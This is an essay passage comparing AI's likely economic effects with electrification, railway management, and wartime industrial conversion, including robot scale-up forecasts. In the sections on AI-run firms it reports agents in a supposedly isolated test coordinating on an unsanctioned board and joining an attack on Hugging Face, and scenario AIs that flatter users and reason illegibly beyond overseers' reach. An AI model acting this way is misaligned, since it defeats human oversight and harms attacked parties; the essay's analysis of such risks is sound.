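Anthropic is also far from a typical company. It makes the technology, its staff understand it, and most of their work is in software that they can change the same day. Its speed of adoption is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an average. Binder, a researcher, says his attempts to automate his research have failed.

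Counting the companies that use AI would be a poor way to fill this gap, because a company where a few people draft emails with a chatbot would count the same as one that had reorganised around AI. A survey in 1899 that counted every factory with a motor would have had the same flaw. The horsepower figures are more informative because they measure how much of the driving capacity was electric. The equivalent for AI would be the share of an industry's work that AI does, along with changes in the industry's output. Because Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about decades concerns high-stakes fields, a rapid rise in that share in hospitals or power stations would be strong evidence against it, while a rapid rise at an AI laboratory would be much weaker evidence.

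Slow effects so far would not prove them right either. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blogger writing as oliviahelens argues that they are wrong to infer that AI is continuous with earlier technologies from the claim that its effects arrive gradually. This seems correct, because people who expect a sudden change later also expect the early effects to be gradual.

### Whether machine workers would have to wait

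Binder thinks electrification is the wrong kind of precedent. He expects AI workers to arrive like skilled labourers, so employers won't have to rebuild their factories to take them on. He adds that slow diffusion would at worst delay an industrial explosion, and he considers a delay of a few years negligible next to the uncertainty over whether AI that can do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

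The history of electric motors supports a stronger argument than the one Binder makes. Replacing a steam engine with a motor and changing nothing else saved perhaps 1% of costs, so a manufacturer could reasonably wait until the old plant wore out. A robot that replaced a worker would save a wage, even if the rest of the factory stayed the same. Binder's example is a robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out power, repairs and the cost of running the AI, and it assumes the robot is as good as the person. Even if these things made the payback period 20 times as long, it would be a little over two years, which is short enough to justify changing a factory that works well.

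Reorganisation would then bring further gains, as it did with motors. Binder points out that production needs dexterity today because people designed every process for workers with hands. A robot at a human workstation is like a motor turning the old line shaft. A factory designed for robots could do without the workstation, and a tool could be part of the robot's arm.

Old plant would also matter less in a new industry that was growing quickly. The first manufacturers to organise their factories around electric motors were often putting up new buildings. The Keating Wheel Company, for example, opened a factory in 1897 with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from a single line shaft. If automated industry doubled every year, as Binder estimates it could, at least half of its plant would always be less than a year old.

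But this applies only once such an industry exists. Its first robots would have to come from today's factories and run on today's power supply, and electrification was slow partly because cheap power took decades to arrive. Robots that share a building with people would also need safety rules and someone responsible for accidents. Jason Crawford expects the transition to take decades, which is more plausible for hospitals, homes and existing factories than for a new industrial site that people seldom enter. The comparison with skilled labourers also holds only if the AI is already as adaptable as a person. A system that needs special equipment and constant checking is closer to a new machine, and companies would have to reorganise around it.

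### Why electricity did not speed up growth

Electricity also supports a stronger objection. Even a technology that transforms an economy may leave its long-run growth rate unchanged. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) discusses this objection as one of nine arguments against very fast growth. Income per person in the United States and other rich countries has grown by around 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, cars, aircraft and computers. If AI is another technology of this kind, it should only keep that trend going.

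Erdil and Besiroglu accept this objection as a sound starting point for new technologies in general. They would not expect even cheap fusion power to cause explosive growth, which they define as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. They argue that AI able to do nearly all human work would be an exception because, unlike earlier technologies, it would stop labour from being a fixed factor. They therefore think it very unlikely that this objection alone rules out explosive growth.

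Kendrick's estimates fit their answer quite well. Productivity grew extraordinarily fast in the 1920s, but manufacturing output grew by only 64%, slightly more than the 58% of 1899–1909 and less than the 79% of the 1880s. In those earlier decades factories had added many more workers and far more capital. Electric motors could help each worker produce more but could not increase the number of workers. Factories used slightly less labour in the 1920s, and higher productivity made up the difference.

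Growth might have fallen below 2% without electricity and computers, just as Moore's law would have slowed without more researchers. This reading weakens the case for explosive growth, because a technology can be enormously useful and still only offset the diminishing gains from earlier ones. AI that automated half of all work might have the same effect. Erdil and Besiroglu's exception applies to AI that can replace people in most or all tasks, so the objection largely holds until AI can do that.

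They also consider slow automation, which they find more compelling than most of the other objections. Suppose people keep a fraction $f$ of tasks and machines do the rest in unlimited quantity. If workers can move freely to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that describes how badly one task substitutes for another. If people keep a tenth of tasks and $\rho$ is −1, output rises 100-fold. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, $\rho$ goes to minus infinity and the factor is $1/f$, or 10. This is the same limit that gave Binder his 20-fold growth when people kept one task in 20.

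The growth rate then depends on how long the change takes. A 100-fold rise spread evenly over ten years means growth of 58% a year. Over 20 years it is 26%, and over 40 years, roughly the time electricity took to transform factories, it is 12%. That would be three or four times as fast as the world economy has grown this century, but well short of explosive growth on Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. Slow enough diffusion therefore lowers the growth rate as well as postponing the explosion, contrary to what Binder says.

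Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the rise would be so even. The last tasks left to people hold back all the others, so automating tasks at a steady pace would give slow growth at first and very fast growth near the end. Productivity in electrified factories also grew slowly for 30 years and then very quickly for a decade, although the delay there came mainly from old buildings and machinery rather than from a few remaining tasks. They also think full automation would take at most about 30 to 40 years once AI starts to speed up growth noticeably. Much of their confidence comes from growth models, which they acknowledge they are applying far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even, given AI that can do most or all human work.

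### Attempts to place AI among past revolutions

Two preprints try to use definitions to settle whether AI belongs in the same category as electricity. In one of them, *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, meaning a break that makes familiar laws, trends and methods of government obsolete. The closest cases he finds are writing, printing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492), the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He thinks institutions eventually absorbed all of them.

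That is true of some institutions but not others. European states and markets absorbed the Columbian Exchange, but the Aztec and Inca empires fell within a few decades of first contact with the Spanish. One can also infer little about growth from the claim. Makrehchi lists the Industrial Revolution as a governable change even though it ended thousands of years of slow growth, so an economy that doubled every few years might also qualify.

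Makrehchi does not rule out a sharper break, and he offers five tests for noticing one. They ask whether:

- simple trends still predict how well AI performs;
- AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight;
- audits and similar controls still reduce harm;
- computing power, energy and data still limit AI;
- labour markets, schools and laws can adapt within years, or changes overwhelm them within months.

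The self-improvement test is the easiest to apply to the 2026 figures. Anthropic classified none of its work as AI operating with no human in the loop, so its record does not meet the test. But because the test depends on whether a person is supervising, the share of supervised work that Claude leads could rise from 26% to nearly 100% without changing the result. The resource test is the most relevant to AI that builds its own infrastructure, because a self-reproducing industry could remove the limits on computing power and energy. Makrehchi doesn't discuss this possibility, and instead has in mind synthetic data and abundant computing power.

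Nogay (2026), in *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*, instead proposes a score called "transition potential", which is a technology's autonomy multiplied by its coupling. Autonomy is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1 that measure how far a system makes its own decisions, carries them out, responds in real time and modifies itself. Coupling is the product of three more, which measure how deeply AI is integrated into energy systems, data systems and physical equipment. A technology counts as a next-generation general-purpose technology if its score exceeds some threshold.

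Manufacturing scores highest at 0.64, the product of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.8 for coupling. Nogay already places it in the AI-run regime, although people still generally direct production. Smart electricity grids score 0.49, finance 0.40 and research laboratories 0.27. He describes the values as illustrative and conceptual, so the ranking reflects his judgement rather than measurements. He also gives no number for the threshold, so nobody could show that a technology had failed the test.

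Electricity is the exception, because it would fail Nogay's test at any threshold above zero. He puts its autonomy at about 0, and multiplying by 0 gives a score of 0 however many factories depend on it. Yet he names electricity as a standard example of a general-purpose technology. He could reply that the test is only for the next generation of such technologies, but it would then measure how independently a system acts and would be little help in predicting whether that system will transform production as electricity did.

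The product does reflect one sensible idea, that capable software has little effect on industry until it controls something physical. Nogay also describes a loop in which AI uses more electricity while helping power grids run better, but he doesn't estimate either effect, so it is unclear whether AI would ease a power shortage or make it worse. A system can also score highly by operating infrastructure it could not build. For example, software that balances a power grid without human help would still depend on people to make and install the transformers.

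## The rise of the managed corporation

American railway companies of the 1850s had less time to reorganise than manufacturers did with the electric motor. Uncoordinated trains collided, whereas a manufacturer could delay for decades and lose only some output. The railways became the first businesses in which salaried managers supervised other salaried managers. They built their own track and outlived their employees, which makes them a natural comparison for AI that builds its own infrastructure.

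The United States had no middle managers in 1840, according to the business historian Alfred Chandler (American Heritage, *Master of Business Historians*). By the First World War, companies with many units and a hierarchy of salaried executives had become the dominant form of business (FutureBlind, *Book Notes*, summarising Chandler's 1977 book *The Visible Hand*).

### Why the railways needed managers

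The companies that built canals and turnpikes seldom ran the boats and coaches that used them. *The railroads* (Chandler, 1995) explains why railways were different. The earliest railways used horses and could often let independent carriers onto their rails. Steam locomotives were much faster, and nearly all American railways had a single line of track, so one headquarters had to control every movement to prevent collisions. Managers tried hauling wagons that belonged to local merchants, but coordinating the wagons, charges and payments proved too difficult.

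Railroads had little margin for error. In August 1853 a conductor on the Providence and Worcester Railroad took his train onto a stretch of single track in Rhode Island four minutes before another train was due from the opposite direction, although the timetable required five. The trains collided head-on, and 14 people died.

Railways were also far larger than earlier transport businesses. According to the notes to an earlier article by Chandler, *The Railroads* (1965), the largest steamboat line on the western rivers had six boats and would rarely have spent more than $175,000 a year, while the payroll of the Pennsylvania Railroad's transportation department alone was over $1 million in 1854.

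### The first organisation chart

Daniel McCallum took charge of operations on the New York and Erie Railroad in 1854. The railroad had nearly 500 miles of track and, according to *Managing Big Business*, 4,000 employees, including hundreds of station agents and conductors who took in the company's money. Rosenthal (2013), in *Big data in the age of the telegraph*, argues that McCallum had plenty of information. His predecessor had sent the first American train order by telegraph in 1851, as American Heritage notes, and reports of accidents and delays now arrived almost at once. The hard part was acting on them, because one late train could hold up many others and nobody could reschedule hundreds of miles of traffic alone. McCallum remarked that the superintendent of a 50-mile railway could be out on the line almost constantly, directing the details himself.

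He solved this by dividing the railway into pieces of about that kind. McCallum and Henshaw's 1855 *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization* shows this structure as a tree, with the board of directors as the roots, McCallum and his chief officers as the trunk, and the divisions and departments as the branches. Superintendents down the line made the daily scheduling decisions, because they were closest to the trains and had the best information. McCallum also set up hourly, daily and monthly reports, and used them to calculate figures such as the cost of moving a ton of freight one mile. The board could then compare routes without following individual trains.

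Besides the Erie's reorganisation, Chandler describes other pioneering ones at the Baltimore and Ohio in 1847 and the Pennsylvania in 1857. *Getting it right the first time*, a paper on anthracite coal and the origins of American management, argues that management developed in a different order from the one Chandler gave, but keeps the basic elements of his theory.

Manufacturers dealt with the railways every day and could see how they worked, but most had little use for a hierarchy until they had enough output to manage. In the 1880s, new machines began producing cigarettes, matches and soup continuously, and the manufacturers set up national sales offices to sell the output. Companies that both made and sold goods on this scale needed dozens of managers, and eventually hundreds.

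Some companies grew much faster than their management did. General Motors, founded in 1908, was the fifth-largest industrial company in the United States by 1919, but it was a loose collection of businesses, and its head, William Durant, took little interest in coordinating them. The businesses were still building plants and stocking up on parts when a recession hit in 1920. By November, sales were a quarter of their early-summer level and the company was struggling to pay its bills. Alfred Sloan reorganised it into divisions under a general office that received accurate data in a uniform format, an arrangement much like McCallum's.

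A company organised this way can replace its members one at a time. A new superintendent takes over the same stretch of line and sends in the same kinds of reports. Chandler thought the hierarchy itself became a source of permanence and growth, partly because salaried managers had careers to protect and preferred long-term stability to the highest immediate profit.

The railways built their own infrastructure in a more limited sense. They planned, financed and owned the track, but they raised unusually large sums from outside investors, and their first building boom helped create the large construction firm and the modern investment bank. In the terms used for self-reproducing industry, a railway had low closure, because it could decide to build a new line but could not make most of what went into it.

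### Companies made of AI copies

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked in a January 2025 essay what a company would look like if all its workers and managers were AIs. In the opening, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he argues that people pay too much attention to how clever each model will be and overlook the collective advantages of digital workers, which "can be copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved at unprecedented speed".

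Copying would remove a delay that every human company faces. A railway that wanted another good superintendent had to find or train one, whereas an AI company could copy its best one as soon as it had the computing power. Merging means combining what different copies have learned, for example by training the next version on records of all their work. Distillation means training a cheaper model to imitate the results of a more expensive one. When an employee leaves, a human company keeps its rules and reports but loses much of the employee's skill, which a company of copies could also preserve.

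The Erie Railroad's experience suggests that passing on knowledge perfectly would solve only part of the problem. McCallum already had the reports but didn't have enough attention to give them. An AI company would have an advantage here, because it could run more copies of the AI to attend to them. But two copies that had read every report could still each send a train onto the same track unless one of them had the authority to decide.

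Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, imagine such a company in detail. Their scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer, as it automates its own research. Large organisations made of its earlier models don't work very well, so OpenBrain trains for teamwork. It gives a model a research problem and a few hundred chips, has it work with a thousand other copies, and scores the result. The company then changes quickly, well before the scenario's robot build-out:

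| Month in 2027 | Copies running | Pace of algorithmic research, compared with no AI | What the human researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 | 4 times | Manage teams of copies |
| June | 250,000 | 10 times | Give high-level feedback; research would slow by half without them |
| September | 300,000 | About 50 times | Barely follow the work |

By June the copies form a corporation inside the corporation, with its own subdivisions and managers. By September the human staff relate to the AIs roughly as the board of directors relates to the company.

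Nobody has built anything like this, but AI agents can already form large groups that nobody designed. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI cyber-security test had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is better evidence that agents can coordinate than that they could run a company, because an attack lasting a few days is much easier to organise than a business that has to satisfy customers and pay its bills for years.

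Copies would also bring their own problems. *American Heritage* says Chandler's managers seem too rational, because real managers spend some of their best energy flattering superiors and undermining rivals. AI workers might have no careers to advance, but in *AI 2027* the models still tell people what they want to hear, which makes their advice less useful when the results of a decision are hard to judge. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a second copy checking the first may miss its errors.

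### Who could refuse, leave or testify

A corporation made of people can break the law only if some of them go along with it, and any of them may refuse, resign or tell a court what happened. This check gets stronger as more people know. If 300 employees know about a crime and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

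If 300 copies all respond identically, the chance stays at 1%. Real employees influence each other and real copies see different information, so the gap between employees and copies would be smaller in practice. Counting 300 copies as 300 potential witnesses would still be a mistake.

Developers could train every copy to refuse illegal orders, and OpenBrain does instruct its models not to break the law. If the training worked, a company staffed by these copies might be more law-abiding than one staffed by humans. But the people in charge of training would decide how the whole workforce responds to an illegal order, and no employer has that much control over human staff.

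Resignation would matter much less as AI copies take over people's work. The copies can't take their experience to a competitor unless someone lets them, and the remaining people lose bargaining power. In *AI 2027*, when the government demands security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they might become whistleblowers. Losing them does the company little harm because so much of the work is already automated.

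Evidence could become easier or harder to get. Copies of an AI model that communicate in writing leave records, which investigators may find more useful than a manager's memory of a meeting. But in *AI 2027*, the models come to reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read, and researchers have to ask the models to translate. A court investigating one of these models would then have to rely on the model's own translation.

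States also slowly learned to control corporations from outside. Early American corporations needed charters, which required a board elected by the shareholders. Federal law did not prohibit competitors from combining until the Sherman Act of 1890, and at first the act may have made some companies larger. A Supreme Court decision in 1895 appeared to allow holding companies, and lawyers soon advised clients to give up cartels and merge into single companies. The court did not order the break-up of Standard Oil until 1911.

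None of these powers requires a company's workers to be human, so law and ownership would still bind a firm of AI copies. It would need a legal owner to hold property, sign contracts and buy electricity. A state could tax it, fine its owners or cut off its power, and large data centres are hard to hide. *AI 2027* partly supports this reply. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop it, and officials arrange an emergency shutdown system for the data centres. But the government also draws up plans to seize competitors' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. A government is unlikely to use its power to restrain a company that it thinks it needs to win a race.

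Taxation would probably carry over best, because a state can tax revenue or electricity use without understanding how the copies make decisions. A break-up would be less effective than it was for oil companies. The new firms could have separate owners and chips but still run the same model, so they might set similar prices without agreeing to.

Ownership gives less control than it seems to. The shareholders Chandler described already lacked the knowledge and experience to direct the companies they owned, and the Erie's board depended on reports from its own managers. In an AI firm, copies of the AI would write the reports. People at OpenBrain need several days to double-check what the AI does in one day. Owners would keep the legal right to dismiss the management, but they would need an independent way to tell when to use it.

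### Why cheaper coordination does not remove the limits on size

Even if AI made coordination almost free, one company would not necessarily absorb the whole economy. The economist Ronald Coase explained why in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). A company does a job itself when managing the work costs less than buying it on the market, including the cost of finding a supplier and agreeing a price. An invention that lowers the costs of both managing and buying, such as Coase's example of the telephone, can make companies larger or smaller, depending on which cost falls more. AI that could manage thousands of AI copies could also find suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work, which would help small companies buy what only large companies can now make.

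Oliver Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) puts the cost of hierarchy into a formula. Suppose each manager supervises $s$ people, and only a fraction $\alpha$ of the work at each level serves the aims of the level above. In a company with $m$ levels below the top, useful output is proportional to

$$(\alpha s)^m.$$

If $s$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.9, adding another level means ten times as many workers at the bottom but only nine times as much useful output, so each unit of output takes 11% more labour. Perfect copying and communication might raise $\alpha$ to 1, if the copies also shared the company's aims. Size would then be neither a handicap nor an advantage, because ten times as many workers would produce ten times as much, and something else would have to determine how large the company got.

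In Chandler's history, markets and technology mostly determined which industries developed giant companies. Even the most able industrialists could not build them in furniture, clothing, leather or textiles, although anyone could copy the railways' methods. Where large integrated companies succeeded, they rarely became monopolies. Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin add that Chandler had no theory of organisational change, which made it hard for him to explain why such companies later lost ground. Good management evidently did not guarantee that they would keep growing, or even keep their position.

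Other inputs can run short too. In the scenario, OpenBrain's 200,000 AI copies in March 2027 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. They make algorithmic research only four times as fast, because extra programming brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research limit its pace. By September the main shortage is computing power for experiments. OpenBrain can't copy chips at will, as it can its AI workers, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC still makes more than 80% of the chips American AI companies use.

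## The conversion of industry in the Second World War

Later in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain turns car plants into robot plants. *AI 2027* uses the American war economy of the 1940s as a guide to how quickly that could happen.

Every American carmaker switched to military production during the war. The government halted civilian car production in February 1942, and Ford's *We Played a Major Role in the "Arsenal of Democracy"* dates the company's halt from 1942 to 1945. Factories that had made cars turned out tanks, guns, engines and aircraft parts. But some of the most famous plants were new. Chrysler made tanks in a government-funded factory outside Detroit, and Ford built bombers on former farmland at Willow Run in Michigan. To these new plants, the carmakers contributed managers, suppliers and production methods more than buildings.

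### A bomber an hour at Willow Run

Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, thought the B-24 Liberator, a four-engine bomber, was to a Ford car what a skyscraper is to a garage. He still proposed to build it on an assembly line, in a mile-long factory that would finish one plane every hour. According to Business Insider, the government first rejected the plan. On 3 March 1941, Ford won a $480 million contract for 800 complete planes and 1,200 kits of airframe parts.

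Workers began clearing trees from the site that month. *Land cleared for Ford's Willow Run plant* gives the plant's floor area as about 3.5 million square feet, and people called it the world's largest factory under one roof. *Inside the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, dates the first bomber's flight to September 1942, which was 18 months after the contract.

Production fell short of the plan into 1943. Ford had to draw new blueprints, obtain custom-made tools, and find and train tens of thousands of workers. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, describes design changes as a particular problem. Ford's methods needed a fixed design because every modification to the plane meant slow and expensive changes to the assembly line, but the government kept modifying the plane. Critics called the plant "Will it Run". Harry Truman, then a senator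 chairing a committee on waste in war production, visited in April 1942 and February 1943, and Ford's explanations did not satisfy him.

*Willow Run Bomber Plant* recounts that Sorensen's team had divided the bomber into 11 major assemblies and 69 smaller ones, and used these to work out the order of construction. Each plane still needed more than 300,000 rivets in over 500 sizes. To save time, Ford replaced some riveted parts with castings. It also shaped the aluminium with hard steel dies, which lasted longer than the soft metal dies that people thought were safer for aircraft parts. In April 1944 the plant finished 453 planes in 468 working hours, about one an hour.

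Production reached that rate 37 months after the contract, and nearly half of that time passed before the first plane flew. Ford puts the peak workforce at nearly 50,000, and more than 15,000 of the workers were women.

The United States had little synthetic rubber industry to build on when Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut it off from most of its natural rubber in early 1942. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that building one took four years, even with massive government funding. Output grew 4.65-fold a year, faster than in any of the report's other cases. But at that rate, an industry that started by meeting 1% of demand would still need three years to meet all of it.

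### What past shocks imply for robots

Denain and Rivière mainly study how quickly manufacturers could respond to a demand shock, a sudden, large rise in how much of a product buyers or governments want. They suppose that robots become able to do most manual work within a few years, so that almost everyone wants them. They first apply past growth rates to robots, then look at what a robot factory needs. They assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, without help from superintelligent AI.

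Their starting point is production in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

The trend is fastest for humanoids, but Denain and Rivière trust it least because the numbers are tiny and most buyers want the machines for research or marketing, as they can't yet do much useful work. Factory space does not seem to be the limit. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that Agility Robotics expected to ship "hundreds" of humanoids in 2025 from an Oregon factory that can build over 10,000 a year. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since companies already buy them for inspection and security.

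For each historical case, Denain and Rivière compare the yearly growth factor of annual production before and after the shock. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
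| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière take an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. This is the range for wartime tanks and planes, and it excludes the higher figure for rubber and the lower one for drones. The drone figure is odd, because they also say that production began in artisan workshops and rose to over 2 million a year, which sounds much faster than 32% a year.

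To apply the range to robots, Denain and Rivière first convert doubling times to annual growth factors. A quantity that doubles every $T$ months multiplies by $2^{12/T}$ in a year, so production of quadrupeds, which doubles every ten months, multiplies by 2.3. If a shock multiplies this growth factor by 1.4, production grows 3.2-fold a year and doubles in about seven months. If the shock multiplies it by 2.2, production grows 5.1-fold a year and doubles in about five months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

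Acceleration can also be measured by comparing doubling times instead of annual factors, and the choice makes a big difference. The doubling time for American fighters fell from 37 months to 8, so growth became 4.6 times as fast. For American tanks it fell from about 9 months to under 6, or 1.6 times as fast. Dividing the quadrupeds' doubling time by 1.6 and 4.6 gives about six months and two months. For robotic arms, the same method gives 62 and 21 months, whereas multiplying the annual factors gives 20 and 10 months. We can't tell from the historical cases which method is right for a product that was growing at a different rate beforehand, so the estimates for slow-growing robots are especially uncertain.

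Denain and Rivière imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. They estimate that three years of wartime acceleration would raise that to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

### Factories and gears

Their second approach gives lower numbers because it includes the time manufacturers need to prepare. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. With unlimited money, Denain and Rivière think a new robot factory would take 6 to 9 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant could cut the Western time to 6 to 10 months, so wartime-style conversion would be most useful where new construction is slow.

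Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 30 Willow Runs. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them looks low. Agility plans to have 500 staff in a 70,000-square-foot factory, and at that density 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that Agility's plans imply a higher number, but expect large factories to need fewer people per square foot. Willow Run alone employed about 40,000 people, although modern factories are much more automated.

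Precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the parts most likely to run short. The humanoid in the calculation uses six planetary reducers, a type that suits heavily loaded joints such as those in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid makers bought them all. The supply of cycloidal reducers, another type, sets the same limit. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers in total.

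Manufacturers can expand production of reducers more easily than production of chips, because the parts don't need clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres instead of nanometres. Denain and Rivière think that after a demand shock, output could rise 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Suppliers of other parts would have to expand too. Current production of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would support only 1.25 million humanoids a year, though public data are scarce and the true capacity may be higher.

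Combining these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. In their view, more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. For quadrupeds, which are simpler to build, their central estimate is 8 to 15 million. They leave out the effect of robots building other robots, which they expect to matter only after manufacturers have deployed many capable robots.

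This forecast is more useful than the historical growth rates alone because anyone can check it against factory openings and orders for gears, but it assumes that the robots already work. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* includes a slower estimate of 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion practical robots. Its example is Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will take years to spread to most cities.

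### The robot build-out in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two endings, and both include a huge expansion of robot production in 2028. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down to make its AI safer, it starts buying car factories in February. The United States makes about a million cars a month, so *AI 2027* estimates that a tenth of the country's car factories might make 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain projects a million a month by mid-year. This total includes humanoids, driverless vehicles and assembly-line equipment, and many of the new machines can't move around.

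In the ending where OpenBrain races ahead, the United States and China set up special economic zones, where they waive the usual regulations. AI systems plan the factories there and instruct human workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Production reaches a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

AI 2027 (Kokotajlo et al.) explicitly bases its forecast on wartime conversion. An appendix describes how countries turned car factories into plane and tank factories, and says that the scenario imagines "something similar, except faster" because superintelligences would manage every detail. AI 2027 guesses that conversion would be about five times faster than it was historically. In support, it cites a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk had built one of the world's largest data centres in about a tenth of the usual time, though it takes this with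 "a massive grain of salt".

Benjamin Todd similarly suggests in 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than has been possible historically. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, uses Willow Run as his example in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He credits its speed to near-unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. He relays the argument that if people in the 1940s could do this in three years, superintelligence could do it in one, but admits that he is sceptical.

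A fivefold speed-up would have cut Willow Run's 37 months to a little over seven. Denain and Rivière think that just refitting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months, so this would leave almost no time to fix the problems Ford had after its first plane flew. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* allows even less time, about five months between the first factory purchases and a million robots a month. AI could have drawn Ford's blueprints faster and kept better track of its suppliers, but it would have had less effect on how long concrete takes to set or a machine tool takes to arrive. The schedule in the race ending is easier to believe, but a million robots a month is still 12 million a year, which is above the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for humanoids three years after a shock. This comparison is a little unfair, because *AI 2027* also counts many other kinds of machine.

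The assumption that a car factory could make about one robot for each car it used to make looks reasonable. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility's factory could make 0.09 humanoids per square foot each year, and car factories make about 0.1 cars in the same space. But the same ratio is a problem for Todd's view that converted car factories could help production reach a billion robots within five years. The world makes around 90 million vehicles a year, so even converting every car factory would fall far short unless robots needed much less space than cars.

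Kokotajlo also reads the war record more optimistically than Denain and Rivière do. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he offers what he labels as wild guesses. He says combat aircraft production seems to have grown tenfold in one to two years early in the war, before growth slowed to a doubling each year, and infers that humanoid production might grow about tenfold a year. Tenfold growth over two years is 3.2-fold a year, not far above the 2.8-fold that Denain and Rivière give for American fighters. Tenfold growth in a single year would be more than twice as fast as anything in their comparison.

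In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at AI Futures Project put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's predicted pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). In August, Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead raised this to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They would expect AI to replace human programmers at the leading company in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, and in early 2028 at 60%. If the rest of the scenario also ran at 75% of the predicted pace, counting from its publication in April 2025, the first factory purchases would move from February 2028 to about January 2029. But these grades mostly concern AI software, computing power and revenue, so they provide almost no evidence about how fast anyone could convert a car factory.

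### What the war economy could draw on

Carmakers in 1942 had little choice about what to build, because the government had stopped their ordinary business and controlled the supply of steel, aluminium and rubber. A company that wanted robot factories today would have to outbid carmakers and their customers for buildings, parts and workers, or persuade a government to intervene. *AI 2027* assumes both enormous investment and government support. Both are possible, particularly if leaders fear losing a race with another country, but the speed of conversion would then depend on politics as well as engineering.

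The war economy also had spare workers. Nearly 15% of the American labour force was unemployed in 1940, and millions of women later took jobs in industry. In *AI 2027*, office workers who lose their jobs to AI move to the new factories for high pay, and they could be a similar source of labour. They would need training, as Ford's riveters did, though an AI system that could watch each person work might speed this up.

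Much of the growth in weapons production came from moving people and materials out of other work. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, but by official estimates the whole economy grew by less than 20% even in the fastest year of the war. Robot production could likewise rise very quickly for a few years while total output grew far more slowly. Wartime figures are therefore reasonable evidence of how fast one industry can expand at the expense of others, but poor evidence of how fast an entire economy can grow.

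At Willow Run, Ford found that frequent design improvements and mass production interfered with each other. Robot makers could face the same problem. *AI 2027* describes AI systems making decades of progress in robot design while the factories are starting up. AI could redesign an assembly line in software much faster than Ford's engineers could on paper, but someone would still have to make and install the new tools. Robot makers could freeze a design for a year and accept that it would soon be out of date, or keep improving it and make fewer robots.

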